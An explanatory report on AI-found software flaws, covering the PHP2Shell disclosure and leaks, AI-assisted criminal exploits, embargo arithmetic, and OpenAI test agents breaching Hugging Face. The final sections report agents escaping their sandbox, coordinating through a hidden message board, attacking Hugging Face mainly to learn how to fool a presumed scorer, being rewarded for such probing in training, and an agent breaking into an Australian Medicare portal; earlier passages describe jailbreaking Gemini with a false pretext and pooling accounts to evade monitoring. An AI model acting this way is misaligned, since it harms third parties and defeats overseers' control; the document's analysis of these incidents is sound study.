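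The drawbacks that had divided the team in 2024 remained. Nearly every request uses PHP's memory management and error handling, so a bad fix could have broken or slowed much of the web. Reports of new attack routes also kept arriving, including more from OpenAI on 18 September. A fix that blocked only the first would have shown attackers where to look for the others.

The team had to finish updates to four supported versions of PHP at the same time. It also made an exception for three older versions, providing repaired source code because so many people still run them. Meanwhile, other reports kept arriving. Between the start of July and mid-October, the security team reviewed more than 100 that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

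The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) came out eight days after Austin's report. It tells volunteers that they can handle a report well without working weekends. The Foundation's own staff worked through weekends on Austin's report, and eventually around the clock.

The patch took 71 days, within the 90 that Project Zero and Anthropic have usually allowed. Under Project Zero's coming 60-day limit, the details would have been due for publication on 10 October, 11 days before the patch. Anthropic's new 30-day limit, even with its 14-day extension, would have run out on 24 September. But Anthropic allows longer for software that is hard to update, and PHP would have a good case for more time. A shorter deadline might have sped up the work, but it's not obvious by how much, because people were already working on it full time.

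### Who heard early

OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it led the coalition and that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and other companies contributed research and technical support, and prepared protections before disclosure. Cloudflare could use virtual patching to protect websites whose owners had not updated PHP.

OpenAI and its partners also informed governments. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) lists CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, and partners in other countries. Chainguard, which supplies ready-built copies of open-source programs, must also have had the fix, because it released it early.

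In the plan that OpenAI based on this case, maintainers have the final say over who is told first. But in this case, OpenAI and its partners approached at least the governments themselves. A small security team could have objected, but it would probably have found that awkward, and it could not have stopped OpenAI from discussing its own finding.

Daniel Scherzer, one of PHP's release managers, had the fix before the announcement and could have used it to protect his own PHP website, but he left the site unpatched. He explained on PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) that the community had trusted him with the fix so that he could help release PHP, not because he was important enough to protect himself first. The project did patch its own site, php.net, before the announcement, which is easier to justify because users would soon go there for the update.

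### How the secret got out

PHP had planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. The times below come mainly from the Foundation and Popular AI.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | An apparent PHP2Shell attack reached one of Amazon's decoy servers | An unknown attacker |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers began to circulate online, with a wrong severity score and release time | Unknown |
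| After the numbers leaked | The release moved from 22 to 21 October | The PHP project |
| Before the release | A video demonstrating the attack went online | Calif, by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Ready-built software containing the fixes came out | Chainguard |
| 21 October, 13:35 | The fixes entered PHP's public code | Scherzer |
| 21 October, 13:40 | The official updates came out | PHP's security team |

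The Foundation says coordination worked well until two days before the planned release. Amazon's record makes that uncertain, because somebody may have known about the flaw three days before the CVE numbers leaked.

The numbers contained no technical details, but people could tell from them that something serious was coming in PHP. Such a hint is more useful to an attacker than it used to be, as Madhavapeddy found with cohttp. Calif took its video down, but copies had already spread. Chainguard's release was probably the most useful to a skilled attacker, because it contained the fix. Anyone who compared it with the previous version had about six hours to study the difference before the official update.

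Moving the release forward shortened the time in which attackers had clues and operators had no patch, but it also gave people who were still preparing one day less. Most operators install PHP from a package built for their operating system, so even after ten weeks of coordination among companies and governments, getting the patch to them depended on the people who build those packages. The podcast's hosts say that the volunteers who do this for Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat were on holiday and had to drop their plans. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) names one of the people who did the work, Ondřej Surý.

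### Shutdowns, attempts and break-ins

Many operators took their websites offline on 21 October while they waited for the patch. Popular AI reports that they included government agencies and media organisations. It cites a Reuters report that governments and institutions across Europe had temporarily suspended their sites, and that an EU agency had warned this might be necessary. Japanese banks also went offline. These shutdowns were precautions, so a site that went offline that day had not necessarily been attacked.

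WordPress published *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) at 13:44, four minutes after the updates, and urged site owners to act immediately. The US National Security Agency soon published guidance as well.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patches came out. Mass activity began shortly afterwards. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. But one person with a script can send the same request to every address on the internet, so the count is weak evidence of how many attackers there were or whether any of them got in. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said at the time that none of the attempts had worked.

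On 26 October, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave US federal agencies until the 29th to install the patches. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel called this "by far the highest quality confirmation" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October.

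Dream, another security company, reported the most serious case. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes what Dream says was a Chinese campaign against firewalls from a large, unnamed vendor. The attackers had written a version of the exploit for that product. PHP2Shell let them run commands on a firewall but did not give them full control, so they combined it with a separate flaw in Linux. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries, and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

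Firewalls are easy to overlook when attention is on websites. A firewall's owner may not know that it contains PHP, and usually has to wait for the vendor to adopt PHP's fix. There have been millions of attempts but very few known break-ins, though it is unclear how many others went unnoticed.

### Whether AI found the flaw before attackers

On the day of the release, OpenAI said that frontier AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Both the claim that AI found the flaw and the claim that it did so first need checking.

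Scherzer disputes the first part. He points out that PHP's developers had known about the problem for two years but lacked the time and infrastructure to deal with it. In August, researchers using AI found a way to exploit it. This was probably the most important contribution, because it turned a bug the team could not agree about into one that everybody wanted fixed. But saying that AI "found" the flaw wrongly suggests that no human had noticed it.

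The dates favour OpenAI on the second part. Calif had a working attack in early August, more than two months before the earliest recorded suspicious activity, on 17 October. But the flaw had existed for more than a decade, and a careful attacker who used it against a few chosen targets might have left no record. Nobody has shown that an attacker had it earlier, though the evidence doesn't rule it out.

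The significance of the 17 October record depends on how the attacker learned of the flaw, which Amazon does not know. Someone in the coalition may have accidentally revealed something about it by then, in which case the researchers found it first. Or the attacker may have found it independently, perhaps with a similar model, which would mean the defenders had lost their lead at least four days before the patch arrived. The request may also have been less dangerous than it looked. Amazon cannot say whether it would have worked against a real server, and PHP's release managers had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the release.

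A leak would be a reason to tell fewer people next time, while an independent discovery would be a reason to release sooner. OpenAI's statement is compatible with both explanations, so it does not help much in choosing between them.

### Whether the response was excessive

By December, people in the field were still arguing about whether all this had been necessary. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

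Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people when their data appears in a breach, made the best argument that the alarm was excessive. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) noted that the catastrophe never happened and that it took days to find even one breach reliably traced to PHP2Shell. He doesn't think this can be fully explained by the usual claim that everyone took the warnings seriously. The web is full of abandoned sites that nobody patched, and attackers would have had every opportunity to take them over if the flaw had been easy to exploit.

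Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, also found the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected. Scherzer said the day after the release that he had yet to see a demonstration that did not rely on another weakness in the server. That is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's statement that researchers had shown a complete attack with default settings, unless he had not seen that demonstration.

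Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* makes a milder complaint. It accepts that PHP2Shell deserved serious attention, but points out that the flaw came in a month full of critical flaws, each with its own alarming headlines. If every flaw is called an emergency, the word no longer helps operators decide what to do first.

By contrast, Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted". Defenders of the response can partly answer Hunt's argument by pointing to the coalition's preparations. A filter at a company like Cloudflare also protects the abandoned sites behind it, although many abandoned sites have no such filter. The attackers who did succeed targeted firewalls, which are much more valuable to a spy than an abandoned blog.

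Hunt is probably right that the flaw was harder to use than people feared. But nobody outside the coalition could have known this on the morning of 21 October, when a video of the attack was circulating, Chainguard had already released the repair and the official patch was still hours away. Shutting down for an afternoon was a sensible choice for a bank or a ministry, even if it later proved unnecessary, because an operator can bring a website back online but can't undo the copying of its database. A shutdown is harder to defend for a site that held nothing private, or for one that stayed offline after its owner could have installed the update. The case for patching quickly holds either way, since a few attackers did get in.

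### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for handling the next flaw that affects many products at once. It said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". Zorz describes the procedure's five stages.

| Stage | What the plan calls for | What happened with PHP |
|---|---|---|
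| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz sent attack routes; PHP's maintainers wrote the fix |
| 2. Early preparation | Selected organisations adapt the fix or prepare filters | Cloudflare and others prepared protections |
| 3. Governments | Responders bring in public authorities | OpenAI and its partners informed US bodies and international partners |
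| 4. A wider circle | Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | The leaks cut the preparation short by a day |
| 5. After release | Responders publish guidance and help operators install the patch | Official updates and warnings came out on 21 October |

Under the plan, three criteria determine which organisations learn of a flaw early: their role in protecting others, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep a secret. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment. Each receives only the information its role requires, such as a description of suspicious traffic or a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls for so long that users are at greater risk.

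OpenAI has asked for advice on some hard questions it leaves open. It wants to know how long such secrecy should last, how to help people who run versions too old to receive updates, and whether a government or operator that has lost normal access to systems it owns or manages should be allowed to use a vulnerability to get in and patch them. In the longer term, OpenAI imagines continuous scanning of the whole internet, with owners warned or their systems patched automatically. The plan would then involve changing other people's computers as well as deciding who hears about a flaw, and owners might reasonably want their consent to be required.

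OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy covers the more ordinary case, in which the company finds a flaw in someone else's software and reports it after a security engineer has reviewed it. When OpenAI introduced the policy in June 2025, it set no fixed deadline for publication because it expected models to find more complicated bugs, which could take longer to fix. It kept the right to publish when it thought the public interest required it.

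Both documents treat maintainers well on paper. The plan gives them the fix and the final say over early access, and the policy lets them work without a deadline. But PHP's experience suggests that a maintainer may sometimes need one. The PHP team had no deadline for the flaw it noticed in 2024, and the flaw was still unfixed when Austin arrived two years later.

The maintainers' final say is also limited. A maintainer can decide whom the project tells, but every finder knows about the flaw independently and could tell someone else. The plan doesn't force a company that disagrees with a maintainer to keep quiet. The maintainers also depend on the coalition for much of what they would need to disagree with it, such as evidence of how dangerous the flaw is and contacts at companies that can block attacks.

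### What each new member adds

A coalition gives a small project help it cannot provide for itself. Wiz and OpenAI kept finding new attack routes while PHP's maintainers wrote the fix. Cloudflare could protect sites whose owners would not read about the flaw for weeks. Because the finders worked as one group, PHP also had a single deadline, whereas three separate finders might have set three different ones.

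Adding members also means more people can leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of accidentally leaking something during the embargo, independently of the others. With 10 members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 members it is about 39%, and with 100 about 63%. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between members, but each new member raises the total.

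The benefit of telling more companies grows more slowly than the risk. The first network company to prepare a filter may protect millions of sites, while the fiftieth hosting firm protects only its own customers. So it makes sense to first tell those who can protect the most people, and to tell the rest only a few days before release, so that they have less time to make a mistake. OpenAI's plan roughly follows this order.

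But PHP2Shell did not leak quite as this arithmetic suggests. Calif published the video, and even the smallest coalition would have included Calif because it had found the flaw. A demonstration video is useful mainly for an announcement, so the slip probably came from preparing publicity rather than protection. Chainguard's early release looks like a mistake in timing the delivery of a fix. Coalitions could reduce both risks without dropping members, for example by agreeing that nobody makes promotional material before the patch is out, or by having the maintainers hold back the final files until the last moment. Nobody has explained the leak of the CVE numbers, so it could still have come from the outer circle.

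Limiting membership is also unfair to those outside the coalition. A member's customers may get protection weeks before a competitor's customers do, and members can advertise this. OpenAI sells the models that found the flaw, Wiz and Cloudflare sell protection against such flaws, and all three gained publicity from helping. Their help was still real, but these commercial interests are a reason to include people with no product to sell among those who choose the members. Governments have no product to sell, but some exploit unpatched flaws themselves.

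It is unclear how the maintainers will be supported after the coalition disbands. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the flaw full time without its funding. On the podcast, the hosts discussed Nils Alderman's proposal that the governments, hosting companies and large businesses frightened by PHP2Shell each give the Foundation as little as $50,000 a year. Scherzer said that with enough money and time, the team might have fixed the theoretical bug in the first place. An earlier fix would have cost much less than ten weeks of emergency work and avoided the need for secrecy.

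Two days after the release, somebody published another PHP flaw that let attackers run code remotely, and it had no patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that PHP expected to fix it in its November updates. The updates came out on 19 November, nearly four weeks after the flaw became public, and fixed seven critical flaws. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, one of these repairs completed the fix for PHP2Shell, which had left part of the problem in place even though experts and models had examined it.

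## The first known AI-built zero-day exploit: the attacker decides

The members of the PHP2Shell coalition disagreed about details, but they all wanted the flaw fixed. Five months earlier, Google had reported that criminals had got hold of a zero-day first and planned to use it on a large scale.

### What Google found

The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes well-known criminals who planned a mass attack together. They had a script that exploited an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, the login step that asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It was the first zero-day exploit Google had identified that it believed was developed with AI.

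The evidence that a model was involved is mostly in the style of the script. It was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and had detailed help menus and a severity rating that the model had made up, all of which are of little use to a criminal. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini.

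The style is good evidence of who wrote the script but little evidence of who found the flaw. To suggest that AI found it, Google argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that fuzzers tend to miss because nothing crashes and that language models are good at spotting. People also find such mistakes by reading the code. Google may have other evidence, but it has not named the criminals, the tool or the model, so outsiders can't check.

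The flaw was also limited, because the script only worked if the attacker already had a valid username and password. But criminals often steal passwords, which is why the second login step exists.

Google told the vendor privately, and the vendor issued a patch. Google says only that it "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said the race to find flaws with AI had already begun, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

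### Later cases, up to December 2026

An "AI attack" can mean that a model found the flaw, wrote the exploit or ran the break-in. The main cases on public record differ in which of these the AI did.

| Case | Finding the flaw | Writing the exploit | Running the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web administration tool, May | Probably AI, with people | AI, with people | No known attack |
| Chinese-speaking users of Claude, up to August | AI, but the zero-days were only "possible" | Not reported | Not reported |
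| Mass theft of passwords and keys, reported in September | No new flaw reported | AI built the campaign's tools | AI |
| PaperCut print servers, August and after | Unknown | Probably AI, after the flaws were public | Not reported |
| exploit_agent, reported in November | AI, from patches that vendors had already released | AI | AI |

The second case comes from Anthropic's investigations. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the operators included undergraduates at a Chinese university and ran Claude on vulnerability research around the clock. One of their workflows, aimed at the built-in software of network devices, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Many agent findings turn out to be false, so some of these probably were too.

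In the September case, agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran the theft in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. CyberScoop reports that criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters also left nearly all the work of one breach to agents. In another breach, they went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. No rule about disclosure would have affected these attacks.

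Attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days in late August, and there is no public evidence that AI helped them. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that probably came from a model.

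The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the most automated case. Google's analysts found a system they call exploit_agent on a server that its Russian-speaking operators had left exposed. The system monitored popular web software for patches, compared the code before and after each patch to identify the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data from victims, and most targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. But these flaws already had patches, so they weren't zero-days. None of the five cases combines a confirmed zero-day with AI at all three stages.

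States are also interested. Google's May report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. Google does not report that either group exploited a new flaw found by the AI.

### Whether the rules slow only defenders

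Honest finders usually check a flaw, report it privately and wait before publishing it. Criminals do none of this, so the rules can seem to slow down only defenders.

That conclusion is mostly wrong for embargoes. An attacker who doesn't know about a flaw can't use it, whether or not he has agreed to any rule. exploit_agent needed vendors' patches to work from. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that attempted attacks on PHP servers surged as details of PHP2Shell leaked. Under an embargo, the maintainer can still start work on the day the report arrives. Operators are delayed, because they could otherwise switch off the affected feature or take a server offline, but this hurts them mainly when an attacker already knows about the flaw.

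The complaint is fairer when applied to checking findings before reporting them. Finding a flaw protects nobody while the confirmed flaw waits in the finder's queue, and an attacker who finds it in the meantime can use it without waiting. Limits on models can be even worse. Claude refused to help Madhavapeddy look for flaws in a library he maintained, so he turned to an open-weight model, and a criminal could have done the same.

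Companies that restrict their models can argue that the limits make attacks harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That is what one would expect if restricting access worked, but the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected and considered notable.

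Refusals seem to hinder attackers less. Google saw hackers get around them by telling Gemini that it was a security expert auditing a router, a false story that takes a minute to write. Others gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases to learn from, which was free on GitHub.

Open-weight models weaken this reply considerably, because nobody has to approve the user and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The security company Forescout found that underground hacking communities were more interested in commercial and open-source models than in the special models that criminals advertise to each other. Hacktron ran eight models in the same harness on one program and found that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but by a narrow and shrinking margin, so restricting access to closed models only delays attackers.

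**Monitoring.** A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people do with it, so an attacker who uses such a model gives the company a record of the attack. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate.

Attackers know this and try to obscure the record. Google describes Chinese groups that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection, and scripts that register premium accounts and cancel them immediately. Such tools can hide one user's pattern of requests from safety monitoring. An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine leaves no record with any developer. exploit_agent used both frontier models and locally hosted ones, so its operators could have hidden some of the work from the models' developers.

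Defenders then have to look for other traces. In the May case, monitoring Gemini accounts probably did not reveal the plan, because Google thinks the criminals used another model. A carelessly run server exposed exploit_agent. Google says that attacks run without supervision currently leave so much evidence that they are easier to detect. That advantage may not last, since an operator can instruct an agent to be careful.

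Rules for disclosing unknown flaws matter less if attackers rarely need such flaws. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* found that attackers got in through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of the incidents it examined from the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. They mainly used flaws that already had CVE numbers. The report also found that stolen or misused identities played a part in 83% of compromises.

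Google's analysts also think attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws, because a patch gives the model a small amount of code to study. Still, Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August is only one month, and Otto doesn't say how many of the 22 involved AI. Google also warns that such counts can change as people discover past attacks. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a public patch, even if the maintainer knew about it.

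Open-weight models strengthen this third reply but make it less comforting. They let more people turn patches into exploits cheaply, so known flaws will probably remain the usual way attackers get in, and operators will have less time to install each patch.

### How long a finder should wait

The case for an embargo depends on how likely it is that an attacker already has the flaw. Suppose that no patch exists yet, and call that chance *q*. If an attacker does have the flaw, publishing it lets operators protect themselves and prevents a net amount of harm, *W*. If no attacker has it, publishing gives it to all of them and causes harm, *H*. Publishing is the better choice when

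*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *H*, or equivalently *q* > *H* / (*H* + *W*).

If publishing would cause three times as much harm in the bad case as it would prevent in the good case, the finder should publish once *q* exceeds 75%.

The chance *q* that an attacker has the flaw grows while the finder waits. If no attacker has it at the start, and there is a fixed chance *r* each month that one finds it, then *q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ after *n* months. The values of *r* below are invented.

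| Monthly chance of discovery by an attacker | *q* after 1 month | *q* after 3 months | Time until *q* reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | Nearly 6 years |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | Just over 6 months |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | Just under 3 months |

When rediscovery is rare, cutting an embargo from three months to one barely changes the risk that an attacker has found the flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is 40% a month, the same cut lowers that risk by 38 percentage points. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic suggests, it is a strong argument for the new, shorter deadlines.

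But models also make exploits easier to write, which raises *H*. If publishing would now do nine times as much harm as it could prevent, *q* has to reach 90%. Even at 40% a month, that takes about four and a half months. The calculation also leaves out the original reason for deadlines, which was their effect on the vendor. A deadline that gets the patch out a month sooner can be worthwhile even if publishing an unfixed flaw would be a mistake.

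Once there is evidence that an attacker has the flaw, *q* is 1 and there is much less to gain from waiting. This is why Project Zero and Anthropic have used a seven-day deadline for flaws under attack. In the May case, as far as anyone knows, the criminals had not yet attacked when Google found their script. Telling the vendor privately was therefore still sensible, but a 90-day wait would have been hard to defend.

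The May case is not evidence of how often two parties find the same flaw independently, because Google learned of the flaw from the criminals' script. Google's report also mentions that Big Sleep, the company's bug-finding agent, helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use. Joyce (2025) had celebrated the agent's progress in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* the previous summer. The agent only assisted, so this was probably not a fully independent discovery either. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, which is better evidence, although neither was an attacker.

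Finding a flaw also requires less skill than it used to. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. An attacker with the same models could have found the flaw just as easily, so a finder like Otto should assume that *q* is already high. This overlap can also hurt attackers, because any flaw that honest finders get fixed may be one that a criminal was saving.

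A finder could estimate the risk that an attacker will find a particular flaw by giving the same code to a cheap open-weight model several times, without a hint, and seeing how often it finds the flaw. Frequent success would be a good reason to press for a quick fix and a short embargo, no matter how long the flaw had gone unnoticed. Failure would be weaker evidence for waiting, because an attacker may have a better harness or be willing to pay for a thousand runs.

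## The Hugging Face breach: agents act before people decide

A person decided to carry out each of the attacks described so far, even when AI did most of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to pass the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the break-in ended.

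The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. Two staff members of METR, a group that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Calif used a few weeks later to search PHP.

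### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, to supply the agents with software packages. The agents also used it to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Who could have acted | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders and on-call staff | An alert led back to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and reaching into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
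| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Artifactory had failed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and cancelled the agents' access |
| 6 July | OpenAI and JFrog | One flaw in Artifactory | OpenAI reported it to JFrog and started a rebuilt copy |
| 7 July | OpenAI | It had blocked the known flaw | It let the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI if it had known | Hugging Face saw an intruder; OpenAI saw nothing | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access |
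| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | An alert showed suspicious activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Their two investigations matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents were responsible | It told the public |

The best chance to prevent the breach came on 27 June, when the responders had already traced the alert to the right test. Their advice is understandable, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about it may not look strange. But stopping the run would have lost only some results and computing time, and OpenAI could have restarted it. The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, but the responders did not discover this until 5 July.

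In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. People in at least two parts of the company had seen the warning signs, but the people deciding whether the rebuilt system was safe had not connected them.

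They therefore treated the problem as a damaged program and a known flaw, and on that view the restart on 7 July made sense. But part of the research model's training had taken place while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned. The first agent that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

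Even the biggest interruption on OpenAI's side seems to have been an accident. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them unexpectedly. The interruption cannot have been a response to the breach, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

### Reporting the flaws to JFrog

OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog privately, as is customary. By then, agents had been using it for ten days. They went on to exploit other flaws that no one at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI reported those after the breach and helped JFrog test the patches. According to Willison, JFrog's release notes list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI.

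The agents had confirmed the flaws, built exploits and used them on real systems before a person could choose among the options. A good disclosure policy could still get the flaws fixed, which helped other companies that run Artifactory, but it could not have protected Hugging Face.

### Why nobody chose the target

Each agent had instructions to exploit a specific flaw in a specific program, and a warning that any other method would fail the task. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way, and in OpenAI's own tests no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

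Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept trying other things. On 9 July, one noticed a private dataset on Hugging Face that might help and asked the other agents whether anyone could get access. Another agent looked for a way in and got access the next day. When a third step gave access to Hugging Face's own servers, hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined the attack. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

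Agents gave each other assignments, but these only partly explain why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, while 66 showed a general interest in obtaining access or equipment that the group could share. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and expected to find something useful.

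Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. It received a reward for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs.

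People decided to run tens of thousands of agents at once, remove the filters, give some agents days to work, and include impossible tasks. These decisions made an attack on somebody more likely, though no person chose Hugging Face or could have named it as the victim in advance.

### How the accounts differ

To Hugging Face, the same events were an intrusion by an unknown attacker. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the company's dates as 9 to 13 July. That period is two days longer than OpenAI's, which covers only the time when agents were inside Hugging Face's main systems.

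OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked for help cancelling them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what its agents had done.

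Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The breach still harmed his company, because the agents took private code and read some private data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

The accounts disagree more about the agents' motives. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. About 60% of the 100 classified agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool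 it, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without attacking anybody.

On this point the outside account is more convincing because it rests on the agents' reasoning at the time. However, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. The remedy depends on which account is right. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were only trying to get them, but if they attacked a company to get past a check, a stricter check could give a similar agent another reason to attack.

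The outside investigators did not examine the human decisions. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions, which did not cover its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned changes. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. The account of what staff knew on 27 June and 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI, with some checking by advisers it had hired. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

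METR wants outside investigators to have much broader access in future, including permission to run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

### Australia learns in September

In another case, the victim learned of the breach only when OpenAI told it. On 18 June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. As in the Hugging Face case, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

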